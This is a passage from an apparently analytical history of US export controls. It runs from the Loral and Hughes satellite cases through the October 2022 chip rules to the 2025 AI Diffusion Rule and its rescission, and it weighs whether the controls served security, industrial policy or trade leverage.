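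Hughes had investigated an earlier crash, in January 1995. A single licensing officer at Commerce approved the release of Hughes's report to China without consulting the State or Defense departments. The Defense Department later concluded that Hughes had given Chinese engineers enough knowledge to correct serious flaws in how they calculated stresses on the rocket and its nose cone.

Rockets that launch satellites have much in common with long-range missiles. The CIA compared 11 kinds of technology and found that six, including engines and fuel, were the same in both, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles. In May 1997 a Pentagon agency reportedly concluded in a classified study that Loral and Hughes had harmed national security, although CIA analysts at the time found no proliferation concerns.

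How much China gained is less certain. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said that any transfers had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally." Kan reports that China had 27 consecutive successful space launches between October 1996 and the end of 2002, after a run of failures. American help may have made the rockets more reliable, but Chinese engineers were also investigating the failures and would presumably have fixed some of the problems anyway.

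Newspapers revealed the criminal investigation in April 1998, and it quickly became a political scandal. Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996, and Clinton had approved another Loral satellite in February 1998 despite a warning that this might damage a prosecution. The head of the Justice Department's campaign finance task force reportedly found no evidence of corrupt influence. Critics were in effect alleging that a security control had become too weak because officials were using it to help business, the opposite of the complaint in the pipeline dispute.

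The House created a committee under Representative Christopher Cox to investigate, and its nine members, from both parties, unanimously approved their report in December 1998. They found that Loral and Hughes had helped China without the required licences, and that the help would be useful in designing future missiles. They cleared Motorola of an allegation that it had shown China how to design a device for releasing several satellites, which might have helped with multiple warheads.

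Loral settled in 2002 for $20 million, without admitting or denying the charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003 and acknowledged that help with rockets could aid missile development. These settlements support the argument by defenders of strict controls that the danger was more than a pretext for hurting trade with China.

### The transfer of 1999

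Before the Cox committee finished, Congress used the 1998 defence authorisation act to order all commercial satellites back under State Department control. Clinton had moved the last of them to Commerce in 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) records that the reversal took effect on 15 March 1999. Satellites then fell under the State Department's arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

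Congress's remedy was imperfect. The 1996 crash happened about nine months before Clinton's transfer took effect, so the transfer couldn't have caused Loral's conduct. Companies also needed State Department permission to discuss rocket failures even when Commerce had licensed the satellite. Congress had a stronger argument in the 1995 case, because Commerce had approved the Hughes report on its own.

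The new law applied well beyond China. American companies now needed arms licences for routine dealings with Japan and NATO countries. A foreign satellite maker needed American permission to export a satellite that contained even one part from the Munitions List, such as a piece of plastic film. Congress was motivated by security rather than bargaining, but the law also covered a good deal of trade that posed little security risk.

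### How much business did American companies lose?

Industry groups and analysts soon blamed ITAR for a collapse in American sales. Via Satellite's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) reported figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* covered an earlier study. Hoffner's *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020) reviewed a 2007 government study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory.

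| Estimate of US share of the satellite market | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, in Via Satellite | 83% on average before 1999 | 50% afterwards |
| Study in the Los Angeles Times | 75% in 1999 | 45% in 2000 |
| Government study, in Hoffner | 63% in 1996–98 | 41% in 2002–05 |

All three show a large fall, but their starting points differ by 20 percentage points. They also can't show how much of the fall the controls caused. The telecommunications industry crashed around 2001, several American satellite businesses failed, and there were too many manufacturers for the orders available. A trade specialist in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) likewise said that changes in technology and demand made ITAR's effect hard to measure.

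Hoffner points out that the industry's figures count a satellite's revenue in its launch year, usually at least three years after the order. Much of the high American share in 1996–98 therefore came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR still applied to most of them. By 2013 the American share had reached 69%, higher than in the late 1990s, while the satellites were still under ITAR.

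The controls may still have done harm, since the share might have been higher without them. Companies in the 2007 study blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, equal to about 1% of American space revenue but 17% of foreign sales. Companies have an interest in blaming regulation, so the estimate may be high.

The clearest loss was in China. According to The Space Review, Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to American controls after 1999 and instead ordered more than six from European and Israeli companies, which cost the United States $1.5–3 billion. China also developed its own satellite, the DFH-4, and marketed it to countries worried about American export policy.

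### "ITAR-free" satellites and the reform

From 2002 the French company Alcatel Space advertised satellites with no parts subject to ITAR, so it could launch them on Chinese rockets without American permission. Thales Alenia Space later took over the business. American companies and officials often cited these satellites as proof that the controls were creating foreign competitors.

For years, Thales Alenia Space accused the State Department of adding ordinary components to the Munitions List to stop the company from selling satellites to China. European Space Agency officials made a similar claim, according to SpaceNews. If they were right, the United States was using a rule about sensitive parts to block the sale of satellites that did not depend on sensitive American technology.

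The company dropped the accusation in 2013, after a State Department investigation found that its satellites had contained controlled American parts. SpaceNews reported that Aeroflex, an American supplier, had wrongly labelled its parts as civilian goods, and that Thales Alenia Space conceded "ITAR-free" was a misnomer. Thales had already abandoned the product line. The satellites showed that customers wanted to avoid American controls, but not that Europe could yet build a competitive satellite without American parts. Europe also had its own reasons to invest in space, as it did with Galileo, its alternative to the American GPS.

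President Obama couldn't move the satellites back to Commerce on his own because Congress had put them under ITAR by law. Defense Secretary Robert Gates supported reform, partly because, he argued, European companies were attracting American customers and engineers. In the defence authorisation act for 2013, Congress let the president decide which satellites belonged on the Munitions List. The State Department narrowed the list in its *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014), and Commerce took over most commercial satellites that November under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014).

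Congress kept the embargo on China, however. Wolf (2014), in *Space Export Controls Update*, lists China with North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism among the destinations to which companies still could not export the satellites. Hoffner argues that this made the reform politically possible, since members of Congress could relax the rules for allies without seeming to help China. The launch quotas had ended before the reform. The agreement with China was due to expire at the end of 2001, and sanctions had already stopped the launches by then.

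The government relaxed encryption controls about three years after the bargain took effect, whereas satellites stayed under ITAR for 15 years. The products themselves explain much of the difference. Anyone with a computer could copy encryption software, and a capable programmer in another country could write a substitute. Satellite makers needed specialised parts from a few companies, many of them American, and even a manufacturer that advertised satellites without American parts still used them. Bernstein could also argue that the government was restricting speech, which no satellite company could argue about its hardware. The satellite industry had to persuade Congress to change a law, and it got relief for sales to allies but not to China.

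## The October 2022 chip controls and the dispute over what they were for

The United States kept its ban on satellite exports to China when it eased the rules for allies in 2014. Within a few years it was also restricting Chinese telecoms companies, and in October 2022 it cut off sales of advanced chips to China. People have argued since then about whether the Biden administration imposed the chip controls for military security or to keep a general lead in technology.

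### ZTE and Huawei

In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies for seven years from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. ZTE had pleaded guilty the year before to illegally sending American technology to Iran, and officials found that it had since lied to them about punishing the staff responsible. The company relied on American parts and had to stop most of its business within weeks.

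In May, during trade negotiations with China, President Trump said he was working with President Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business, and he linked this to the larger trade deal. Commerce lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and agreed to replace its board and accept American-chosen compliance monitors. The terms were harsh and did address the offence, but Trump had publicly tied the punishment for breaking export law to a trade negotiation unrelated to Iran.

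According to Just Security, the official reason for restricting Huawei, ZTE's larger rival, shifted from Iran to the danger of back doors. In May 2019, days after Huawei went on the Entity List, Trump said the company might become part of a trade deal, which was unrelated to either reason.

The listing did little at first, because companies argued that goods shipped from factories abroad were not American exports. In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. According to The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, the move persuaded some analysts outside government that the United States had both a chokepoint and the legal means to use it. Several of them joined the Biden administration in 2021 and began planning controls on all of China.

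Biden had approved the plan by early 2022. His officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100, which was about to enter full production. In August, they privately told Nvidia that it needed licences to export the A100 and H100. China held large military exercises around Taiwan that month, and a former official said they made the controls more urgent but did not cause them.

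### What the rule restricted

BIS released the public rule on 7 October 2022. It covered much more than chips:

| Target | What now needed a licence |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chips above the new performance limits, and computers containing them, if they were going to China |
| Supercomputers | Many less powerful chips and computers, if the exporter knew they were for a Chinese supercomputer |
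| Chipmaking | Certain listed tools, and any item under US jurisdiction if it was for a Chinese plant making advanced chips |
| Support by US persons | Help from American citizens, residents or companies to those plants, even with foreign equipment outside US jurisdiction |

Under the October 2022 controls, an American engineer in Shanghai could need a licence to service a Japanese machine. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined a supercomputer as a system that could perform at least 100 quadrillion operations per second at 64-bit precision, or twice that at 32-bit, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. The plants it counted as advanced included those making logic chips (the kind that process data) at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer.

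BIS would presume denial for most license applications, but it would consider applications case by case for chip plants in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries. Such owners are less likely to help the Chinese military, but the exception also protected their investments.

### The reasons BIS gave

The reasons BIS gave in the Federal Register were mostly military. It said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to improve its military planning, logistics, radar and electronic warfare, and to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also objected to China's use of AI to monitor its own citizens.

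The rule also applied to civilian buyers. BIS argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military industry, made it hard to know who would end up using a product. This is a real problem for anyone writing export rules, but the argument has no obvious limit, much like the Pentagon's case in the 1970s against selling the Soviets computers for commercial use. When a member of the public objected that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips, BIS conceded that this might be true of some weapons but said that the most advanced ones, and the supercomputers used to design them, needed better chips.

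The law also shaped the reasons BIS gave. The Export Control Reform Act lets the government restrict what Americans do, rather than what they ship, for only a few purposes, such as preventing help with nuclear weapons, missiles or foreign military intelligence. BIS therefore had to connect ordinary work at a chip plant with weapons of mass destruction. In its 2023 reply to comments in the Federal Register, BIS admitted that some of the work might have no such connection, but said there was a "significant possibility" that it would. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Biden's team had stretched the existing law as far as it would go.

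BIS was concerned that AI would make the Chinese armed forces and police more effective. The legal ground for the rule was not AI safety, in the sense of preventing accidents or a loss of human control over AI systems. BIS came closest to a broader concern in 2023, when it agreed with a public comment that unmonitored AI and supercomputers could fall into the wrong hands and threaten the world, though that comment was about misuse rather than accidents.

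### The 2023 revision

BIS revised the rule partly because of Nvidia's A800 and H800, chips for China whose slower data connections exempted them from it. BIS concluded that these chips could train AI models almost as well as the chips they were based on, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre whose former staff had helped design the controls.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about connection speed. That was enough to catch the two chips, since both had a total processing performance above 4,800, although officials said a new limit on performance density would catch them, according to Export Compliance Daily. The density limit mattered more for smaller chips. A data-centre chip with a total processing performance of 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92, which meant about 270 square millimetres of silicon or less. BIS treated gaming chips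 more leniently, although the fastest still needed approval for China, through a quicker process.

BIS also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries and, for the first time, took into account where a buyer had its headquarters. Under CSET's reading, BIS would probably refuse an H100 to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba but allow one for a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud. The changes were meant to stop Chinese companies from building data centres abroad to train the models they could no longer train at home.

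Officials disagreed about how strict to be. The Wire China reports that the Commerce Department, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, but the White House and the other three departments refused. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, later became an issue in trade talks.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

Three weeks before the 2022 rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described a more ambitious goal than BIS later did. He told a technology summit on 16 September that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

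To stay two generations ahead, officials would raise the export limit whenever American chips improved, so that China could always buy older models. They would leave the limit unchanged if they wanted the largest possible lead. BIS kept its main threshold at 4,800. Nvidia's best chip of 2020, the A100, barely exceeded that, while its best chip in the comparison by Del Sozzo and colleagues is at roughly twelve times the threshold.

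Sullivan also praised the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden had signed in August. The act provided $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research in the United States and restricted recipients from investing in China in ways that would harm American security. Sullivan said that keeping an edge in science and technology was both a domestic and a national security issue. After the use of export controls against Russia that year, he described them as a possible "strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries.

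Jake Sullivan sounded more cautious five days after the rule came out. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), given at Georgetown on 12 October, he said the restrictions rested on "straightforward national security concerns" and adopted a phrase already popular in think tanks, "small yard, high fence," which means strictly protecting a small set of technologies. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), he promised to limit controls to technology that could "tilt the military balance" and denied that the United States was imposing a technology blockade, though most of the speech was about industrial strategy.

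A government can want a "small yard" of only a few controlled technologies and also want a very large lead in them. But advanced chips have so many uses that protecting even a few of them affects a large part of the economy.

Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, argues that the "yard" of protected technologies was large from the beginning, because American officials also described biotechnology and clean energy as matters of national security. As a criticism of the 2022 rule, this seems unfair, because Sullivan named those fields mainly as places to invest, and BIS did not restrict wind turbines or medicines. Triolo's argument about the chipmaking limits is better, because leading companies were already making chips at 7 and 5 nanometres when BIS set its threshold for "advanced" logic chips at 16 and 14.

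### Bringing in the Netherlands and Japan

The controls on chipmaking tools would have achieved much less if China could have bought similar machines from ASML in the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron in Japan. The United States negotiated with both governments for months in 2022, but they were reluctant, so it acted alone in October. Alan Estevez, who led BIS, called this a "down payment" to show that Americans would bear some of the cost first. American toolmakers complained that foreign rivals could keep selling to China.

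In January 2023 Sullivan met his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately in Washington. His gift to them was a piece of white cloth embroidered with three arrows, which refers to a Japanese story about being stronger together. Both governments agreed before January was over to follow the American lead.

The talks were private, but American officials said publicly, as BIS had, that the purpose was to keep advanced chips and AI from strengthening the Chinese military. Sullivan said in April that the allies had acted on their own security concerns. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan mainly wanted to prevent China from developing military AI. Suzuki added that the Japanese government could accept losing sales in China but not a conflict with the United States.

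Raimondo, who became more involved in the negotiations, later said she had to make sure China couldn't buy from Japan, Korea or Europe what it could no longer buy from American companies. This makes sense if the aim is to deny China the technology, but an American toolmaker would have asked for the same thing, so the request alone couldn't reassure an ally who suspected a commercial motive. Just Security reports that allies became more doubtful of the security rationale over time and wondered whether the United States was really competing with China for business.

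The Dutch and Japanese later tightened their controls, though not as much as the United States wanted. They disagreed with the United States about which companies and tools to cover, and about whether their engineers could keep servicing machines in China. Neither country had the veto it would have had in CoCom. In December 2024 the United States claimed authority over advanced chipmaking equipment made anywhere in the world, but exempted both countries.

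### Was there anything to drift from?

Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, argues in CSIS's *Export Controls* that the 2022 controls addressed narrow security concerns and that officials later used them to raise revenue, pursue industrial policy and bargain over trade. The opposing view is that the administration wanted economic and technological primacy from the outset, so the controls never had a narrow purpose.

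BIS's replies to the public in the Federal Register mostly support Howell. BIS denied that the controls were "protective trade measures." When a commenter warned that China might respond by flooding the world market with cheap older chips, BIS replied that the rule was not meant to affect such chips and that other authorities should deal with the problem. BIS would probably have taken more interest in this warning if it had been trying to protect American chipmakers.

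The controls also cost American companies sales. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024, although Nvidia's sales there almost tripled because of the rapid growth of AI. A 2024 New York Federal Reserve study cited by Triolo found that export controls impose significant costs on the American companies whose technology they are supposed to protect. A government that cared only about its companies' profits would not have chosen this policy, but one that wanted to hold back a rival industry might have accepted the losses.

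The same replies also contain evidence for the opposing view. BIS said its controls were consistent with the policy Sullivan had described, including the goal of a larger lead. Asked about the CHIPS Act, it said the best policy would both restrict key technologies and promote American and allied leadership. Biden seems to have wanted both. Former officials told The Wire China that he urged them to keep the chip controls "surgical" but told them to "go for the jugular" in the broader economic and technological competition with China.

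This evidence shows that the administration was seeking a broad lead over China in 2022, a larger goal than the phrase "small yard" suggested. That makes it hard to treat later talk of winning an AI race as a new purpose. But the evidence doesn't show that BIS wrote the export rule to help American business. The subsidies came from a separate law, and a country can want a lead in technology for military reasons.

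The 2022 and 2023 rules did not let China or Nvidia trade minerals, investment or a share of sales for relief, and a government that wants the largest possible lead has reason to refuse such offers. Sullivan later told The Wire China that strong chip controls should not be up for negotiation. Officials who later negotiated over them therefore departed from the 2022 policy on either reading of it. There was precedent for such bargaining, since Trump had linked ZTE's punishment to a trade deal four years before the chip rule.

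## The AI Diffusion Rule: country tiers, chip quotas and rescission

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended its chip controls from China and a few dozen other countries to the whole world. It set quotas on the computing power that most countries could buy, and offered larger quotas to governments that reached agreements with the United States. Harithas (2025), writing for CSIS, described a shift from simple restrictions on China to an interventionist framework covering who could buy chips, how many, and where they could put them.

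The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so the quotas never took effect. The rule is still worth examining because it combined measures against smuggling with instructions about where companies should build data centers, sometimes in the same provision.

### Three groups of countries

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January, gave companies until 15 May to prepare. After that, they would have needed a licence or an exemption to export an advanced data-centre chip anywhere. The rule treated three groups of countries differently, and people soon called these groups tiers.

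The top tier was the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy as many chips as they liked for use in those countries. They had to certify once that they wouldn't pass the chips to prohibited users and would get permission before renting them to outsiders to train the most advanced models. A company's headquarters also had to be in one of these countries, so the German subsidiary of a Polish company could not use the exemption.

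The bottom tier was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Little changed for them, since they already faced a presumption of denial.

The middle tier contained all the other countries, about 120 by the Taipei Times (2025) count, including close partners such as Israel, Mexico, Poland and Switzerland. Officials would approve licences for a middle-tier country by default until it reached its quota, and would refuse them after that.

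A quota limits how many chips could be diverted from any one country. But BIS gave every middle-tier country the same basic quota, so Malta could buy as many chips as India. Officials who cared only about smuggling would presumably have given larger quotas to countries with good customs enforcement and smaller ones to known transit points. A uniform quota makes more sense as a way to stop any country outside the top tier from building a very large AI industry.

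### What the quotas came to in chips

BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which has to be converted to mean much to a buyer. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the basic country quota for 2025 to 2027 works out as:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips

The other limits come from the same division. The last column uses the best Nvidia chip in the comparison by Del Sozzo and colleagues, which is 3.54 times as powerful as an H100.

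| Limit | TPP | In H100s | In the newer chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer in one year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 480 |
| One middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 14,100 |
| The same country after an agreement with the United States | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 28,200 |
| One approved national operator in one country, by 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 | 90,400 |

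The quotas limited computing power, so a country buying newer chips would have got the same amount of computing from fewer chips. It would have fallen further behind the leading American data centres, which had no limit. BIS planned to review the allocations each year but gave no figures beyond 2027.

The exception for small orders was generous. According to the White House (2025), orders below 1,700 advanced chips did not count against a country's quota, and the overwhelming majority of orders, especially those from universities and hospitals, were that small. This was an improvement for countries that had needed licences since 2023. It left some risk of diversion, since a smuggler could have bought through several unrelated companies. BIS tried to reduce that risk by counting subsidiaries with their parent company and requiring sellers to report any shipment equal to about 200 H100s before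 it left.

A middle-tier government could double its country's quota by giving assurances to the United States. The White House said these agreements would align the country's policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy with American ones. Export controls and technology security bear on whether chips end up in China, but clean energy has no obvious connection to it, and asking for it in return for chips was a mild form of bargaining. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis described the rule as an attempt to formalise the use of AI exports as leverage for geopolitical and technological concessions.

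### Approved data centre operators

Large cloud companies couldn't have worked within quotas of 50,000 chips, so BIS let companies that met strict security standards become "validated end users" and buy chips without a licence for each sale.

There were two kinds. Universal status was for companies based in the United States or the 18 allied countries, and allowed them to build data centres almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. In return, they had to observe three limits on where they put their chips:

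- at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allied countries
- no more than 7% in any single country outside that group
- for American companies, at least 50% in the United States

Under the rule, an American company with computing power equal to a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and another 250,000 there or in allied countries. It could have put the remaining 250,000 elsewhere, with at most 70,000 in any one country.

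That last figure is larger than the basic quota for an entire middle-tier country, and approved operators' chips did not count against the quota. Two or three big American cloud companies could therefore have put more chips in Poland than all unapproved Polish buyers combined could have bought, apart from small orders. This would have made renting from an American company the easiest way for much of the world to get computing power.

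The 75% limit has a reasonable security rationale, since diversion is probably less likely in Japan or Germany than in many other places. The 7% limit also has one, because a government that hosts a large share of a company's chips could threaten to seize them, and BIS required operators to have procedures against seizure. The 50% limit is much harder to explain on security grounds. A chip in Norway is little or no more likely to reach the Chinese army than one in Ohio, and BIS had already exempted Norway from the quotas. The 50% limit was industrial policy. Officials could still say that the United States is safer with the biggest data centres under its own laws, but that is an argument about where to build an industry.

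The second kind, national status, was for companies based anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, and covered one country at a time. Its limit rose every quarter, from 40,000 H100s at the start of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of that year, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. The risk of smuggling doesn't fall each quarter, so the schedule can't have been mainly about diversion. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explained its three-year plan as a way to limit the largest clusters of chips "at any given time" while giving companies some predictability. In other words, officials expected others to catch up with today's data centres eventually, and wanted to control how fast that happened.

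Most of the security conditions were demanding measures to keep chips from adversaries. Server areas could have no windows, and operators needed either guards patrolling around the clock or intrusion detection with a 15-minute response. Operators also had to account for their chips twice a year and vet the people who worked near them. Applicants for national status had to explain how they would show that the chips had not moved to another country, for example by measuring how long signals took to travel to a nearby secure server.

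One condition served both security and American commercial interests. Approved operators had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or certain networking equipment from Chinese companies. Equipment from a hostile state can be a security weakness in a data center that holds valuable AI models. Huawei would also have lost customers, many of them to American suppliers.

### Controls on model weights

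BIS also controlled the export of AI models for the first time. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. BIS required a licence to export the weights of "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. By default, it would refuse licences for users based outside the top tier.

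A middle-tier country that used its whole quota of 50,000 H100s on one project could have trained a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations, though by 2027 such a model would have been well behind the leaders. An H100 can do up to 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so 50,000 of them can do about 4.9 × 10^19 and would reach 10^26 in 23 days. No real training run gets full speed out of its chips, but even at 40% it would take about two months. A buyer with 1,700 chips, the small-order limit, would need almost five years at the same rate, so that limit kept buyers well away from training such a model.

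BIS dealt with this partly by claiming authority over the models themselves. It created another version of the foreign direct product rule, so that a model trained abroad in a data centre full of advanced chips could fall under American export law. Approved operators also needed permission before training a controlled model outside the top tier of countries, or training one for a company based outside that tier.

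The controls on model weights had large exemptions. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt however powerful they were, as were closed models weaker than the best open one. The threshold therefore rose as open models improved. BIS probably had little choice, since there is little point in restricting a model when a stronger one is free. But an open model from any country, including China, could have removed the control from a range of American models. American and allied companies could use their own models in most countries without a licence if they stored the weights securely, and customers everywhere could still use a model over the internet without receiving its weights.

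The controls on model weights look less like industrial policy than anything else in the rule. Stealing weights is a way around chip controls, because the thief gets a trained model without needing the chips used to train it. The conditions mostly concerned storage and access. But the controls still favoured some firms, because American companies had an easier time selling their models abroad than a Polish or Indian company would have had with an equally advanced one.

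### The authors' case

Biden's officials had three main worries. Chinese buyers were getting chips through other countries, and a rule covering only some destinations encouraged them to route chips through others. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. Finally, someone might steal the weights of the best models from a poorly guarded data centre. A worldwide system with approved operators, customer lists and chip counts would have helped with all three, though operators could still have rented out chips for running models and for training smaller ones.

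BIS also gave broader reasons than it had in 2022. It cited American intelligence and homeland security assessments that AI could help people with little expertise develop weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Such people might be anywhere, so this reasoning supported a worldwide rule better than worries about the Chinese army did. It was also closer to AI safety researchers' concerns than anything in the earlier chip rules, though it was still about misuse.

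Jake Sullivan also said openly that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models (the most capable ones) in the United States and closely allied countries. The White House said that the United States must not "offshore" the technology, and that the world's AI should run "on American rails." These aims serve security if AI becomes as important to military power as Sullivan and the rule's other supporters expected. They are also economic aims, and the White House cited both security and economic strength in the title of its announcement.

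BIS quoted the Export Control Reform Act on the need for American leadership in technology but, somewhat oddly, did so to explain why it was giving companies 120 days to comply and comment rather than to justify the quotas.

### Companies object

Nvidia called the rule an attempt to "rig market outcomes" presented as a measure against China, and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. It also said the rule would do nothing for security and would cover technology already found in gaming PCs. The gaming complaint was overstated, because BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres from licensing outside the arms-embargoed countries. The complaint about market outcomes was better founded, given the 50% limit, although Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips and has obvious reasons to dislike any quota on them.

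The most detailed attack came from Oracle, the American software and cloud company. Glueck (2025), an Oracle executive, responded to a draft of the rule in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, ten days before the rule's publication. Glueck accepted that the United States should control the development of frontier models and the use of AI abroad to design weapons of mass destruction, but objected that BIS was regulating nearly all commercial cloud computing to do so. Glueck argued that data centres large enough to train a frontier model use too much power to hide, so BIS could have monitored those and left the rest alone.

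This argument works well against concerns about secret frontier training but less well against concerns about smuggling, since smugglers can move chips in small lots and assemble them in China, where BIS can't inspect anything. Glueck dismissed the smuggling concern, saying that sellers track their chips closely.

Glueck also predicted that the rule would shrink the market for American chip companies by 80% and hand it to the Chinese, but gave no calculation. The prediction looks implausible in the short term, because Chinese chipmakers' production capacity was tiny compared with Nvidia's and they had plenty of customers at home. The longer-term worry is more reasonable, because a government that expects to run out of quota has a reason to help a rival supplier grow.

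In an aside in the post, Glueck wrote that the rule's supporters inside the government claimed to be protecting the big American cloud companies from foreign competition, and replied that Oracle didn't need the help. This is an opponent's account of what officials said, so it should be treated with some caution. If it is accurate, some officials saw an advantage for American firms as a purpose of the rule, even though Oracle, one of the firms it was supposed to help, opposed it.

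### Allies in the second tier

The rule split the European Union, placing ten members in the top tier and 17 in the middle. The 17, listed in the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), include every part of the EU that was once in the Soviet bloc except the former East Germany. On the day of the announcement, the European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* objected that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Members of the European Parliament added that the tiers would interfere with the single market, in which goods are meant to move freely between member states.

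Poland, a NATO member that sees itself as one of America's closest allies, objected to its place in the middle tier. President Andrzej Duda said that Washington had put the country in the "second basket," according to Small Wars Journal, and the government asked for an explanation. The practical harm would have come slowly. A deputy minister told Polish radio that the country was using less than 10% of the new limit and would have no trouble that year or the next, as Notes from Poland (2025) reported. Looking further ahead, Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, took the rule to mean that middle-tier countries should forget about developing their own superintelligence. That was a fair reading, given what Sullivan had said about keeping frontier training in allied countries.

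Switzerland had a similar complaint. According to Digitec, its economics minister, Guy Parmelin, said that the classification was not transparent and that it was unclear why Switzerland was not in the top group. Swissinfo reported that the national supercomputer, Alps, used 10,752 Nvidia chips, roughly a fifth of the basic quota, although chips delivered before 2025 did not count towards it. Its managers had enough chips for the time being and were mainly worried about an upgrade between 2028 and 2032.

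In April 2025 the Swiss government confirmed that it had hired an American lobbying firm to help it get full access to AI chips. Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips* cites newspaper reports that the contract also covered lobbying against the 31% tariff President Trump had just announced on Swiss goods. Chip controls and tariffs are legally separate, but a small country dealing with Washington that spring had good reason to raise them together.

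Some of these placements are hard to explain on security grounds. The White House said that the 18 had strong systems for protecting technology and interests aligned with those of the United States, but that doesn't explain why Switzerland was left out. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, shared the administration's worries but recommended keeping something like quotas only for countries able to overtake the United States in AI, namely the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It also wanted to keep the protections for model weights and make small sales easy everywhere. That would have preserved much of the security benefit without offending allies such as Poland.

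### The announcement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department said it was rescinding the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who now led BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department justified the decision by saying the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status.

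Both reasons were true. The security conditions were expensive, and the allies were plainly annoyed. But neither reason concerned whether chips were reaching China. Commerce didn't say that smuggling had declined, that remote use mattered less than Biden's officials thought, or that other measures would protect model weights. Its reasons also didn't apply equally to every part of the rule. Officials could have calmed Poland and Switzerland by moving them into the top tier, and the weight controls affected only the handful of companies able to train such large models.

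Commerce did publish three pieces of guidance that day, on the risks of using Huawei's AI chips, on letting Chinese companies train models with American chips, and on spotting smugglers. These touched on diversion and remote use, but they warned companies about possible consequences, which is much weaker than counting chips and inspecting data centres. None of them dealt with the theft of model weights.

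Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had shown interest in March in bringing export controls into trade talks, according to Verdict. Two weeks before the announcement, Freifeld reported in *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules* that the administration might replace the tiers with agreements between governments, which could make chips an even more powerful tool in trade negotiations. Without published quotas, each government would have to ask the US how many chips it could have and on what terms.

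This doesn't show that officials dropped the rule in order to bargain. They gave up whatever leverage the quotas had provided over Poland and Switzerland, because in practice exporters went back to the 2023 rules, under which neither country needed a licence. They kept leverage over countries that still needed one, including the Gulf states, which were also the richest new customers. A second Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis, from May, described the Biden rule as a compromise between control, promotion of American technology and leverage, and said the new administration might pursue any one of these more aggressively. Deals with individual countries soon followed. The European Union's trade deal, in August, included $40 billion of American AI chips and a promise of security standards to keep technology from leaking.

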